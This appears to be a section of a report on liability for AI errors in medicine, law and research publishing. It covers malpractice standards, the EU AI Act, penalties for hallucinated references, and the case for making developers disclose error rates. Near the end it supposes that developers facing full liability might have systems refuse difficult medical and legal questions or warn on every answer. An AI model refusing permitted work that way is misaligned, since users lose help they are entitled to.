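Malpractice law, which in the United States is mostly state law, determines whether a doctor has to pay an injured patient. The patient generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor in the same field and that this caused the injury. Wrong AI advice therefore doesn't excuse a doctor who should have recognised the error, and rejecting correct advice isn't automatically negligent.

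Suppose a system recommends twice the usual dose of a drug. If the doctor follows the advice and the patient is harmed, she will have to justify departing from normal practice. If she gives the usual dose and the patient would have done better on the higher one, she has a good defence. The standard encourages doctors to follow AI advice when it agrees with normal practice and to distrust it otherwise. This limits the damage from confident errors, but it discourages doctors from following a system that is right about an unusual case.

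The balance could change as AI becomes part of normal care. A patient's lawyer may then ask why the doctor ignored a warning the system had recorded. There appears to be little case law on doctors' use of language models, so these points apply general principles rather than settled rules.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, such as a hospital that uses it. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy and to state the accuracy metrics in the instructions. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or ignore its output. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

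These requirements are not yet in force for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes the regulation that postponed them, which was published on 24 July 2026. According to the law firm VdA, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. National Law Review reports that medical devices belong to the second group.

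The Act covers the three professions unevenly. AI that helps a court research or apply the law is on its high-risk list, but a private lawyer's research tool generally isn't. Software that exists solely for scientific research is outside the Act. Article 15 doesn't specifically require calibration figures, although Boie and colleagues' results show that a more accurate system can be worse calibrated.

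### Authors and their references

The medical journal editors' group ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. According to Enago's *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations*, the new text says AI systems can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for the work. The machine-learning conference ICLR requires authors to disclose any use of a language model. NeurIPS (2026) exempts routine uses such as grammar editing from disclosure, but holds authors fully responsible for all content and tells them to verify their citations. Its listed penalties for ethics violations include revoking a paper's publication status and informing the authors' institutions.

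ACL, a leading conference on language technology, rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 meeting after final checks found that they cited works that don't exist (ACL, 2026). Software flagged the references and human experts confirmed each one. The authors must go through the normal resubmission process.

arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, suspends authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output. A fake reference counts as evidence, as does a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. After the suspension, some authors must first submit work that has passed peer review, typically three times, CERN Courier (2026) reports. Co-authors normally share responsibility. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would leave it to the group to identify and punish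 the member who posted the paper, though it might suspend that person too.

A fake reference justifies examining a paper closely, but it doesn't prove that the results went unchecked. FlowingData (2026) quotes arXiv's view that unchecked output "means we can't trust anything in the paper". On a statistics blog, Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, asks whether conferences should retract papers with fake references or let the authors correct them. Suppose 20% of papers contain unchecked results, and fake references appear in 10% of those papers and 1% of the others. A paper with a fake reference then has a 71% chance of containing unchecked results. The other 29% of papers with fake references would have been properly checked apart from the reference.

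Enforcement is also limited. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 hallucinated ones. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction. Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed arXiv's suspensions but doubted that it could enforce them at scale. Gault (2026) reports that monthly submissions to arXiv nearly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and that arXiv limited researchers to two a month in October.

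These penalties give authors a strong reason to check their references, because a fake one is easy to prove, but less reason to check their results. An author could verify every reference and still publish a number attached to the wrong experiment, which was the more common fault in the AI-written papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined.

### Users or developers?

A common principle in the economics of law is that whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost should be responsible for it. Those who would hold users responsible argue that the professional using the AI is usually that person. A lawyer has the client's file and can open the cited decision, while a developer with millions of users sees neither. Naming one responsible person also prevents everyone from blaming someone else. The sanctions and publication rules largely hold the professional responsible.

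The opposing argument is that users can't decide how much to check without information that developers are better able to collect. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand described negligence as failing to take a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. With an AI system, B is the cost of a check, and P is the chance that the answer is wrong and the check would catch it. This is the same as the checking rule, q × d × L > c. (Malpractice law relies more on professional standards than on this formula.) A professional can estimate the cost and the loss, but she may have no idea of the error rate. Developers can measure it across many cases, and they control the training that affects calibration. Yet Hu and colleagues found no calibration metrics in the recent technical reports they listed.

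An average error rate isn't enough, because error rates can differ widely between types of work. Suppose a firm has 100 contract clauses, a missed fault costs $10,000, and a $600 review finds 80% of faults. The system errs on 17% of the 20 cross-border clauses and 2% of the 80 domestic ones, or 5% overall.

| What the developer discloses | What the firm reviews | Average total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
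| The overall error rate | Nothing, since 5% is below the 7.5% threshold | $50,000 |
| The rate for each kind of clause | The 20 cross-border clauses | $34,800 |

If users alone are responsible for errors, they have a reason to check AI output or avoid AI, but developers have less reason to publish unflattering error rates. Some of the users held responsible are also poorly equipped to handle that responsibility. About 885 of the American entries in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, compared with 587 involving lawyers.

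Making developers pay for every wrong answer would give them a strong reason to improve calibration. But they might also refuse difficult medical and legal questions or attach a warning to every answer. Users would have less reason to check the answers, and developers would pay for errors they couldn't have prevented, such as a memo that is wrong because the lawyer left out an important email.

A duty to disclose error rates would leave the final check with the user. It would encourage developers to measure performance on particular tasks, but also to choose tests that make their products look good, so a regulator would need to require common tests or outside auditors. Developers would have to update the figures with each model, and a hospital would still need to test the system on its own cases. Disclosure could also increase users' liability. A doctor who knew that a system often missed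 ruptured aortas would find it harder to defend sending a patient home on its advice.

The case for imposing both duties is stronger than for either alone, because developers can't read every client's file and professionals can't infer a reliable error rate from the few answers they see. To be useful, the disclosure should include error rates by type of task and level of confidence, and how often the system declines to answer.
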